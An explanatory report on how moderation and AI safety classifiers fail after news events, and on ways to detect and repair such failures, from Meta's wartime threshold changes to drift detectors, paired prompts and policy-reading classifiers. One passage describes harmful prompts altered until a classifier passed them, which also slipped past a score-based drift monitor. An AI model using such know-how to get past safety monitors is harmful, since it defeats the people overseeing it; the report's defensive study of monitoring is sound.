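An operator who can't retrain a classifier in time can still change its threshold. Meta did this after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. According to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal story, hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram, and managers made the automatic filters stricter. One manager said the comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filters again for those territories only. Employees objected in an internal forum for Muslim staff.

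According to the Middle East Institute, Meta normally required 80% certainty before its systems removed an inflammatory comment. It reportedly lowered this threshold to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone.

If the certainty score is a true probability p that a comment is hostile, a simple formula describes the trade between misses and over-blocking. Let C_miss be the harm done by leaving a hostile comment up and C_over the harm done by removing a harmless one. Removal is the better choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_over, which means when

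p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss).

Each threshold therefore implies a view of how bad the two errors are.

| Threshold | Harmless share of comments scored exactly at the threshold | Implied harm of one wrongful removal, compared with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 times as great |
| 40% | 60% | Two thirds as great |
| 25% | 75% | One third as great |

On this reading, Meta first treated a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss, then as a third as bad, a twelvefold change. When it lowered the threshold from 40% to 25% in the Palestinian territories, most of the extra comments it removed would have been harmless.

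But a change in prevalence can justify a lower threshold even if a company's priorities stay the same. Suppose the ratio of hostile to harmless comments rises sixfold, while comments of each kind look the same as before. By the formula for correct and false flags, a comment that the old classifier scores at 40% now has an 80% chance of being hostile. A comment scored at 25% would need a twelvefold rise to reach the same chance. Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports a five- to tenfold increase in the number of comments, but the calculation needs the share that were hostile.

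The example of the attack shows the opposite problem. If a war mainly brings harmless comments that resemble hostile ones, their scores are too high, and lowering the threshold blocks even more of them. Both problems can occur in the same week. To find out which is larger, someone has to label a sample of that week's comments, ideally in each language.

Meta's tools didn't cover all languages equally. The Intercept (2023) quotes the Wall Street Journal's finding that Meta had not been using its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on Instagram comments because it lacked data. Changing a threshold can't reduce misses where no classifier is running. The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026) reports that an audit commissioned by Meta found in 2022 that the company wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content. This imbalance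 existed before Meta lowered the threshold.

### A removal and an appeal decided by the same classifier

Meta also lowered the threshold of a separate classifier that detects violent and graphic images and videos. This change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta's moderation decisions, reviewed the consequences.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024) concerns an Instagram video from November 2023 that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near the hospital in Gaza City. Meta's software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier had "a high confidence level" that it broke the rules. Meta reconsidered the removal only after the Board chose the case. It couldn't establish that the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited. It said that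 even if the video did show them, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had posted it to raise awareness.

The Oversight Board said when it announced the decision that the lower threshold "may have" made the lack of human oversight worse. That caution is justified, because a highly confident classifier might have removed the video at the old threshold too. The Board also found that Meta's automated systems did not seem able to put a warning screen on a graphic video when the caption condemned the violence. No change to the threshold could correct this weakness. A war multiplies the number of such videos, so a weakness that had affected few users in peacetime now affected many.

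Operators normally learn from appeals that they are over-blocking. Here the same classifier decided both the removal and the appeal, so its mistake looked like a correct removal followed by an unfounded appeal. Human Rights Watch (2023) documented a wider pattern of wrongful removals of posts supporting Palestinians and blamed it partly on overreliance on automated tools. These cases show that a problem exists, but calculating an error rate would also require a count of all decisions.

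The event alone did not cause these errors, because Meta had deliberately changed the system. They show how the response to an event can create a second problem. Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but by 11 December 2023, more than two months after the attack, it had not returned them to their earlier levels. A threshold chosen for the first days of a war can become outdated as the number of comments falls, just like the threshold it replaced. Meta did limit one consequence. When its software removed a video because it matched one already judged, Meta did not count the removal against the user's account.

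An error of this kind could easily go unnoticed in companywide figures. According to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*, Meta reported in December 2025 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content on Facebook and Instagram and that more than 87% of removals on Instagram were correct. Both figures can be true because Meta removes little of what people post. If one region produced 0.5% of all posts and a war raised the share of posts wrongly removed there from 0.1% to 2%, the worldwide rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.11%, although people in that region would be 20 times as likely to lose a harmless post.

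### More flags than people can review

Meta did not repeat the threshold change when Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war in June 2025. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) reports that Meta's crisis protocol was active but its automated moderation kept its existing models and thresholds. The case concerned an AI-generated video of ruined buildings that a supposed news page had posted on 15 June as live footage from Haifa, Israel. The video received more than 700,000 views.

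A classifier flagged the video the same day and put it in the queue for outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. Six users also reported it, but Meta's software didn't prioritize their reports for human review. AFP, a news agency that checks facts for Meta, had rated a very similar video as fake. The Board suspects that Meta's software matched too narrowly to apply that rating to this copy, perhaps because it had text across it. After the Trump shooting, Meta's software had matched too broadly and labelled a genuine photograph.

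The classifier worked here, but the safeguard as a whole still failed. False flags can cause the same failure even when the number of harmful messages sent stays constant. In the example of the attack, suppose staff can review 12,000 flags a day and take them in random order. Before the attack, they review all 10,900 flags and stop the 900 harmful messages among them. Afterwards, they review 59% of the 20,400 flags and stop about 530. The number of harmful messages that get through rises from 100 to about 470 a day, though the number sent and the classifier's 10% miss rate haven't changed.

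It is unclear how much the war contributed to the missed video. The Board says Meta often flagged more possible misinformation than fact-checkers could handle, so the queue may also have been too long in quieter weeks. The case shows only that leaving the classifier's thresholds alone doesn't prevent a failure if the people who check what it flags are already overloaded.

The larger war that began in February 2026 has produced less evidence about thresholds. The Intercept saw internal records in which Israel's government asked Meta to take down posts that supported Iran or showed missile damage, and Meta complied in some cases. Meta's rules also prohibit many kinds of praise for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, so when the Guards fire missiles in a war, far more posts can fall under the same rule. A researcher who found a jump in removals that spring would need to separate out the effects of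 these requests and rules before attributing it to a classifier.

The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) covers two videos posted in February 2026 to document the killing of protesters the month before. Meta removed both and restored them only after the Board raised them, as it had done with the Al-Shifa video more than two years earlier. The Board doesn't say whether software or a person removed them. Restoring such posts months later repairs little of the damage. The Board points out that they are most valuable in the hours and days after an event, when relatives are looking for the missing and journalists have few other sources.

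### Slow drift in what people ask

What people send also changes without any particular event. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for their data. Seegmiller and Preum divided 479,000 opening messages in English by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months.

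They then trained small language models on messages up to a certain month and compared each with an otherwise identical model trained on messages up to a later month. Both answered new messages from the later month, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The model with older data lost 44% of these comparisons, won 37% and tied 16%. Excluding ties, it lost about 54%, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good.

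Seegmiller and Preum also measured how much the messages had changed, using a score that is close to 1 for similar collections and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples from the whole period scored 0.96, while samples from different times averaged 0.54. Both the change in messages and the losses tended to grow with the gap in time.

Their headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, comes mostly from other comparisons. Models lost 87% of the time when they were trained on data from a different group of users and 88% when the data came from users in a different place. The user groups were more alike than the months, with a score of 0.61, yet the loss rate was twice as high. A larger measured shift therefore doesn't always mean a higher loss rate. The study's design may explain part of the difference, because the two models compared over time had training data from many of the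 same months, whereas the user groups didn't overlap.

The study provides little direct evidence about safeguards. Seegmiller and Preum used a version of WildChat that excludes toxic conversations, the ones a safeguard is meant to catch. They had GPT-4o judge how well the answers followed instructions, so the results don't show how often a safeguard would miss harmful messages or block harmless ones. They do show that a classifier calibrated on one month's messages will soon receive noticeably different ones. In a small sample, later messages were longer and contained more instructions about format, which might confuse a classifier trained on short messages but not affect another. Monthly averages would also hide a surge that lasts a day.

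*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports the errors of a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and used on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. That change took most of a decade, so a hospital that checked its model once a year would have had several chances to notice it. In the spring of 2020, by contrast, the share of patients with an alert in Wong and colleagues' hospitals rose from 9% to 21% in six weeks, and Michigan's nurses were fed up with the alerts within four weeks of the first COVID-19 patient.

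## How to notice a failing safeguard without labelled data

A chatbot operator has no equivalent of the nurses who could complain about false alarms at the Michigan hospital. The operator sees every message and classifier score immediately, but learns late or never which decisions were right. Privacy rules can make this even harder to learn. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) notes that major AI platforms offer settings under which they keep no data or restrict which messages staff may read. Under these settings, an operator can count a safeguard's decisions but can't have people check them.

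Without labels, an operator can watch the safeguard's inputs and scores for changes, or check a small number of its answers by other means. Checking answers takes more work, but only this helps when the right answer changes while the inputs stay the same.

### Why confidence is a poor warning

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its prediction. If confidence dropped when the classifier started to fail, it would warn the operator without the need for labelled data.

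Sahoo and colleagues tested this on online comments, half of them toxic. Their classifier took as input each comment's embedding, a list of about a thousand numbers with which a language model represents a text. The researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments and left the classifier unchanged. They measured its performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for random guessing.

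The noise reduced the classifier's ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Mean confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator monitoring it would have seen a modest dip. Of the errors, 72% had a confidence above 0.8, and predictions with 90% confidence were right 56% of the time.

The arithmetic of the classifier explains this. It multiplies the embedding z by a list of weights w and adds a constant b. A positive sum means toxic, and the further the sum is from zero, the higher the confidence. Noise ε changes the sum to

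w·z + w·ε + b.

The extra term can raise a comment's sum from well below zero to well above it. The verdict is then wrong, but confidence stays high because the sum is still far from zero.

The noise stood in for an update to the language model that produces the embeddings, not for a news event, and Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may change embeddings differently. The noise may also have been larger than the turn of about 1° in the embedding that they say preceded the collapse. By their formula for random noise, a change of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and turns the embedding by about 31°. The experiment shows that confidence can stay high while a classifier collapses, but it is weaker evidence that small updates cause such collapses.

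Confidence is also a poor guide to individual misses. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained small models called probes to predict when a safety classifier's verdict was wrong. One kind of probe used only the classifier's confidence score, and the other used its internal state, the numbers it computes on the way to a verdict. They tested both kinds on items in a public dataset that were harmful but that the classifiers had passed as safe. For the classifier Llama Guard 3, the confidence probe caught 22% of these items and the internal-state probe caught 70%. For WildGuard, the figures were 6% and 38%. The classifiers were confident in most of their wrong "safe" verdicts, so the score revealed little about these misses. A company that uses a classifier only through an API can't read its internal state, and both kinds of probe need labelled examples for training.

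### How a drift detector works

A drift detector compares recent inputs or scores with an earlier reference sample. The version that Leong tested watches a classifier's scores:

1. The operator stores the scores of the first 100 or 200 messages as a reference, which then stays fixed.
2. The detector keeps a window of the same number of recent scores. Each new message pushes out the oldest.
3. After each message, it calculates how far the window differs from the reference.
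4. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The measure in the third step is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. Let F(x) be the share of scores that are no higher than x. Then

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

If 90% of the reference scores but only 65% of the recent ones are no higher than 0.1, D is at least 0.25.

Two samples of 100 messages differ somewhat even when nothing has changed, and a detector that checks after every message has many chances to raise a false alarm. Leong therefore ran the detector on 50 streams of ordinary messages and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of the largest D from each stream. With only 50 streams, this threshold depends on the two or three streams with the highest values. The share of unchanged streams that set off an alarm ranged from 2% for one classifier to 9.5% for another.

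The KS detector can't see a change that leaves the scores as they were. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings instead, so it may notice new subjects or wording even if the classifier gives them familiar scores. It needs a function k that is close to 1 for two very similar messages and close to 0 for two very different ones:

MMD² = (average k among old messages) + (average k among new messages) − 2 × (average k between old and new messages).

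If both groups come from the same traffic, an old message is about as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the result is close to zero. Leong randomly regrouped reference messages 1,000 times and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceeded.

*Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting distribution shift, also describes a simpler option. It runs a separate KS test on each dimension of the embedding, with a stricter threshold for each test to account for the number of tests. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which repeated some of the *Failing Loudly* experiments, notes that MMD detects a change in class proportions only through its indirect effect on the inputs. Concept drift may not affect the inputs at all.

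### What drift detectors caught in tests

Leong's main experiment consisted of 800 runs with four safety classifiers and five kinds of new messages. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a safeguard). In 86.8% of the runs, the KS detector raised its first alarm after the change and raised no alarm on a comparison stream without the change. The remaining runs had false alarms, either before the change or on the comparison stream. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 messages, and the average for each combination of classifier and message type ranged from 24 to 94.

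These results come from an easy task. Leong warns that the new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so the experiment measured how well a constructed change in scores could be detected, not a loss of accuracy. A working classifier gives harmful prompts high scores, which set off the alarm. If the classifier mistakes them for harmless prompts, the scores may hardly change and the alarm may not go off.

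A smaller experiment by Leong shows this blind spot. It used 22 harmful prompts that software had altered until a classifier based on the DeBERTa language model passed them as safe. The detector monitoring that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The prompts were deliberate attacks, and four lost their alterations because the test software cut long texts short. But new slang that a classifier mistakes for harmless text would also receive low scores, which would give the detector just as little evidence of the failure.

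In another test, MMD detected the change in all 120 runs, as soon as it had a full window of new messages. Its speed can't be compared with the KS detector's, because the KS detector had to work with windows that mixed old and new messages. On unchanged traffic, MMD raised false alarms in 0–10% of windows, depending on the classifier, but each classifier had only 30 windows.

Real traffic is also more varied than a test dataset. When Leong added computer code, creative writing and long conversations to the harmless messages, the KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator who buys a detector with a ready-made threshold may therefore get so many false alarms that staff start to ignore them.

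A bigger obstacle is that a news event usually affects only a small share of messages. Suppose a share q of recent messages is of a new kind, with scores distributed as G, and the rest are as before. Then

F_recent = (1 − q) F_reference + q G,

and, apart from random variation,

D = q × max |G − F_reference| ≤ q.

The KS statistic D can't exceed the new messages' share of traffic. In one of Leong's experiments the alarm threshold was 0.187, so a new subject that grew to 10% of traffic would rarely have set off the alarm, however unusual its scores were. In a simulation, the KS detector needed a share of about 20% to detect the change in at least 80% of runs.

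Comparing larger windows of messages can reveal smaller changes. If two separate samples of n messages come from the same traffic, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. This limit is 0.19 for 100 messages and 0.002 for a million. In the invented example from the first section, a new kind of harmful message replaced 5,000 harmless ones in a day's million. The two distributions then differ by about 0.002 at the classifier's threshold, and D can't be more than 0.005. Comparing two whole days might just reveal the change, but a detector that sensitive would also react to weekends and school holidays. Running a separate detector on messages about one subject, such as voting, is more practical because the new messages make up a larger share of those.

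Another option is a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small deviations over a long period. In Leong's simulation it detected a share of just 4%, after about 930 messages. Its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unknown, because one run gave 6.6% and another close to 100%, and Leong did not find out why.

Sandoval and Topcu tested a more gradual change. They added one of ten categories of harm that their probes had not been trained on to ordinary traffic, and raised its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They did this ten times for each category and also ran the monitors on 90 streams without any change.

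| What the monitor watched | Changes detected | Typical share of new items at the alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, with a KS test | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| Errors predicted from the internal state | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| Number of low-confidence verdicts | Not reported | Not reported | 90 of 90 |

Low-confidence verdicts made up 6.1% of the traffic used to set the confidence monitor's threshold and 7.3% of the later, unchanged traffic. That small difference set the monitor off every time, which made it useless. The other two monitors did well but needed many examples. The steady increase implies that about 570 new items had arrived by the time of the KS test's typical alarm, and about 420 by the internal-state monitor's. Some of these were harmless, and the classifier blocked some of the harmful ones. In a product with a million messages a day, a few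 hundred new items would never make up 11% of traffic.

The reference sample also becomes outdated as ordinary traffic changes, so Leong recommends replacing it gradually during long use. But the updated reference may include traffic from the failure, which would make the failure harder to detect. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences in which they added each detected category to the reference before introducing the next. In two of the sequences, the fourth or fifth category set off no alarm.

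### Asking a second model

An alarm shows that messages or scores have changed, but not whether the safeguard now makes more mistakes. A second model can check the safeguard's decisions one by one, even where privacy rules keep people from reading the messages.

Faulkner and colleagues tried this with three safeguards and 13 public datasets of harmful and harmless text. They held back each dataset in turn, so that the second model had no labelled examples from it, much as an operator has none from the week after an event. The best results came from giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples from the other datasets. Assuming that every decision was right would be correct 58% of the time for the weakest safeguard and 69% for the strongest. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether their decisions were right 84% and 83% of the time, respectively.

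The researchers also trained smaller models that gave a probability that each decision was right. On unfamiliar datasets, these probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average, so an operator can't use them to estimate the current error rate. They were better for ranking decisions, because those with low probabilities were wrong more often. An operator could send those to a stronger model or, where the rules allow it, to a person.

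The second model can also miss failures caused by events, because its knowledge is also frozen. If its training data ended before a voting rule changed, it may approve the same outdated answer that the safeguard let through. It would need access to recent information, or at least a knowledge cutoff after the change.

### Reading a random sample

Where staff may read messages, a random sample of all traffic, including what the classifier passed, gives a direct estimate of the miss rate. If staff read a share r of the traffic and it contains k faulty cases, the probability that they see at least one is

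1 − (1 − r)^k.

In the invented example, misses rose from 100 to 3,100 a day out of a million messages. Staff who read one message in 1,000 would have found about one miss every ten days before the event and about three a day after it, with a 95% chance of finding at least one on the first day. That means reading 1,000 messages a day, which is a lot, but several people could do it.

The calculation assumes that staff recognise every miss they read. If they recognised only 38%, as the moderators did in the test of teenagers' slang, they would find just over one a day, and their chance of finding at least one on the first day would fall to 69%.

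Sampling works badly for rare failures. If an event causes ten misses a day instead of 3,000, the same staff have a 1% chance of seeing one on any given day. They can raise that chance by reading more messages about whatever is in the news, but they then have to weight the results when they calculate the overall miss rate, because the sample no longer represents all traffic.

Users find some rare failures without any sampling, though it took six weeks with Alexa's answers about Kamala Harris. They can see that something is wrong when the product refuses a harmless question. But a voter can't tell that the deadline they were given is last year's, and someone who wanted harmful instructions and got them has no reason to complain. Users therefore tend to report over-blocking and public embarrassments, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a safeguard still catches what it should.

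### Questions with known answers

An operator can also create labelled data by asking the product questions with known answers. In a dated question set, each question is stored with its correct answer, the date that answer takes effect and, if known, the date it expires. Software asks the product these questions every day and compares its answers with the correct ones for that date.

This test works for concept drift because a person supplies the new answer. If an operator had updated its test set on the evening President Macron called the early French election of 2024, it could have seen by morning whether its chatbot still gave 2027 as the date. If nobody had updated the set, the software would have marked 2027 as correct and the operator would not have noticed the error.

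The test questions should include some whose answers haven't changed. If the product starts getting those wrong too, the likely cause is a technical fault or a model update rather than a recent event. Asking each question several times also helps, because a language model's answers vary. An error that occurs in one answer out of ten has only a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts.

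During the 2024 US election period, Anthropic tested daily how Claude responded to misinformation about the vote. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that for the 2026 midterms, the company wrote more than 200 questions about topics such as candidates, dates and voting procedures, each in three wordings. The published results on how often Claude searched don't show how often its answers were correct, so a test of this kind also needs correct answers to compare against.

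People outside the company can run such tests too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests language models using more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and records what they refuse. Its records showed that refusals changed over time. Similar monitoring of Microsoft's Copilot could have shown the week its election refusals dropped in 2024, which might have helped to distinguish a deliberate change from decay.

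A fixed set of test questions covers only the subjects its writers thought to include, so a perfect score on voting deadlines is no evidence that a system recognises new drug slang. Faulkner and colleagues point out that such tests measure how a system handles the test questions, which may differ from what users send.

### Paired prompts

Paired prompts can reveal some failures even when nobody knows the ideal answer. These are two test questions that differ in one name, date or word and should receive the same treatment, such as "Why should I vote for Trump?" and "Why should I vote for Harris?" The product may answer both or refuse both, but if it answers only one, something is wrong.

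Anthropic uses a related method to measure political bias. It asks a model to respond to prompts from opposing political viewpoints, and another model grades whether both responses show the same depth and engagement. A model that defends one position at length and the other in a single sentence scores poorly. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 95% for two Claude models.

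Anthropic says it runs the evaluation before each model launch, so an operator who wanted to catch the effects of later events would have to repeat it on the deployed product. The average score could also hide a failure. If one pair in 1,000 fails completely, the average falls by only 0.1 percentage points, even if that pair concerns the two main candidates for president. A monitor should therefore report each failed pair separately.

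Grading a pair of responses for even-handedness is easy when one is a refusal and the other is praise, but harder when both look polite. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded a subsample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Testers can also compare prompts that should receive different treatment. Anthropic's election tests from April 2026 matched 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. A model that refused everything or answered everything would fail, so the test can reveal both misses and over-blocking.

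### Grouping conversations by subject

Test questions and targeted samples depend on someone guessing where a failure might occur. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns that nobody thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it processes a large sample of conversations:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
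2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and a short description.
4. The tool arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which staff can sort by size, growth or classifier score.

In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so an operator could afford to run it daily.

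Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about US politics in the months before the 2024 election. Staff looked through the clusters for unexpected harm, examined some more closely and removed accounts that broke the rules, mostly by producing campaign material. Anthropic reports that election-related activity rose from under 0.5% of overall use to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. A doubling is easy to see in a list of subjects sorted by growth, but a KS detector run on all traffic would have had little chance of detecting it, since D could hardly have risen by more than about 0.01.

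Clio can also help find a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers could look for mistakes in the clusters where they differed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They wrongly flagged discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information.

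The same comparison could also reveal mistakes caused by real-world events, although no event caused these ones. If an operator repeated it every week, a new cluster with high ratings and few flags would suggest misses, and one with low ratings and many flags would suggest over-blocking. However, the ratings are least reliable for new subjects. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model may misinterpret slang or miss new developments in the news when it summarises a conversation. If it mistakes a new insult for a harmless joke, as the classifier did, the cluster will have low ratings and few flags, and the comparison won't reveal the miss.

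Clio is also unsuitable for detecting rare behaviour, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It normally drops small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers might extract private information from Clio, gives a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster as an example. Anthropic removes the minimum for safety investigations, but a handful of conversations may still end up in a broad cluster whose title doesn't mention them. Some customers' data is also unavailable, including that of organisations whose agreements don't let Anthropic retain it.

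### Which method suits which failure

Each method depends on a condition that an event can easily upset.

| Failure | Suitable method | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A surge of messages on one subject | Drift detector for that subject | The threshold comes from the operator's own traffic |
| New slang that the classifier passes | Random sample of passed messages | Reviewers understand the slang |
| A new date, rule or helpline number | Dated question set | Someone enters the new answer |
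| A name missing from a list | Paired prompts | Someone adds the name to the test |
| Harmless messages blocked | User reports, sample of flagged messages | A person, not the same classifier, reviews them |
| A use that nobody foresaw | Topic clusters | Enough people do it to form a cluster |

The Alexa fault shows how much the choice matters. Fox Business reported 225 requests for reasons to vote for Harris over six weeks, or about five a day. There were 14,000 requests about Trump in the same period.

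A drift detector would have been almost useless. Five requests a day are too few to notice among everything else people ask a voice assistant. Even if Amazon had run a detector only on requests for reasons to vote for either candidate, D could have risen by at most about 0.016, because 1.6% of those requests were about Harris.

Random review would probably have failed too. If staff had read one in every 1,000 of all Alexa requests, their chance of seeing even one of the 225 in the whole six weeks would have been

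1 − 0.999^225 ≈ 20%.

For a 95% chance of seeing a violation, reviewers would have had to read about one request in 76. Sampling only the requests about the two candidates would have required far less reading, and Amazon could evidently identify those requests, since it counted them. A random 100 of those 14,225 requests would have had an 80% chance of including at least one about Harris, and a reviewer who knew Amazon's policy would have recognised the answer as a violation.

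A daily pair of prompts would have needed no user traffic. It would have exposed the difference as soon as Harris entered the race, provided that someone had added her name to the test. Amazon's staff had not added her name to the overrides, so a test that took its names from the same list would have compared Trump with Biden and passed, because both prompts would have been refused. The test should therefore take its names from another source, such as a daily count of the politicians mentioned most often in the news.

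## Updating a safeguard after the world has changed

Once a test exposes a missing name, staff can add it within minutes. Other failures take longer to repair, because the fault is in the weights of a classifier or model, or because nobody has yet decided what the new rule should be. The table starts with the quickest repair.

| Repair | What it takes | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
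| Manual override or prepared non-answer | One edit | A question that staff know about | Wordings the software doesn't recognise |
| System prompt | One edit and some testing | A fact or instruction the model lacks | Separate classifiers |
| Written policy or library of past decisions | New rules or new labels | A rule that has changed | Messages the classifier misunderstands |
| Correction layer around a classifier | Hundreds of labels and access to the classifier's internal state | Errors that the internal state reveals | Errors that leave no trace there |
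| Retraining | Many labels, computing power and testing | New wording and new kinds of harm | Whatever changes afterwards |

An override is the quickest repair but also the crudest, because it replaces right answers as well as wrong ones. Meta's prepared non-answer about the Trump shooting, for example, withheld true news. An expiry date on each override would at least make someone decide whether to keep it. Adding the missing fact to the system prompt does less damage, since the model can still answer. But it doesn't help if a separate classifier blocks the question before the model receives it.

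### Classifiers that read the policy

Developers train a conventional classifier on thousands of examples labeled according to a policy, and the classifier infers the rules from those examples without receiving the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that instead receive the written policy along with each message, reason about both and return a verdict. An operator can therefore change a rule by editing the policy. OpenAI uses an internal version in its own products and can update policies there faster than it could retrain a classifier.

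This flexibility reduces accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model applied several policies at once and had to be right about all of them. The larger downloadable model did this for 46.3% of texts and the internal version for 52.2%. The standard is strict, since 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five policies and errors were independent. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

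Reasoning about every message is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the messages that the slower model reviews. Like a word list, these classifiers may miss a message in new slang. The slower model then never reviews that message, so editing the policy doesn't help.

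Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether such models follow the policy they receive. They took texts that broke a rule, then deleted that rule and kept the others, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model built to read policies, switched to the correct verdict in only 36% of cases. The general model Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%. DynaGuard was the most accurate of the three with the original list, so an ordinary accuracy test would have favoured the model that was worst at adjusting to a deleted rule.

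*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with images. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, pairs 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 cases. For example, a policy for medical education may allow a nude picture that a family service must block. The policy-shift score gives a model credit only if it handles the same image correctly under policies that require different decisions.

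| Model | Accuracy, all policies | Policy-shift score | Accuracy, 12 held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 | 78.3% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 | 69.9% |

Llama Guard 4 did little better than guessing. A likely reason is that developers trained and tested earlier Llama Guard models on one fixed list of harms, as *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it. It had the best overall scores, but its accuracy fell from 86.3% on familiar kinds of policy to 69.9% on the held-out ones, where Gemini did better. A policy rewritten after an event is new to the model, so the lower figure is more relevant. But Gemini takes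 about six seconds per image, compared with 0.16 for PolicyShiftGuard.

Smaller models may reduce the computation this method needs. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report that their 3-billion-parameter policy-reading model can match or beat much larger classifiers with fixed categories. But the saving depends on how an operator uses the model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) ran Shieldstral ten times per post, once for each type of harm, to apply the social network Bluesky's policy. It also found that another safety model judged everything by its built-in policy unless a software setting overrode that policy. A deployer that missed this setting could edit its own policy without changing the model's judgments.

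Someone also has to write the new rule. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts policies from web searches. In several subject areas, its drafts were competitive with sections written by experts. But soon after an event, such a search may mostly return pages written before the event.

### Relabelling past decisions

An operator can also store its policy as a collection of decided cases. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, developed such a system at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu:

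1. A model summarises a new post and picks out the phrases that might break a rule.
2. Software finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled ones.
3. Each of these that is similar enough casts a vote for its own label. If none is, a person decides.

When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected posts in the library without changing the models. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. A policy change gave 10,000 of them a new label. CaseLaw's average recall across the four levels fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, while the recall of a model trained on labelled posts fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

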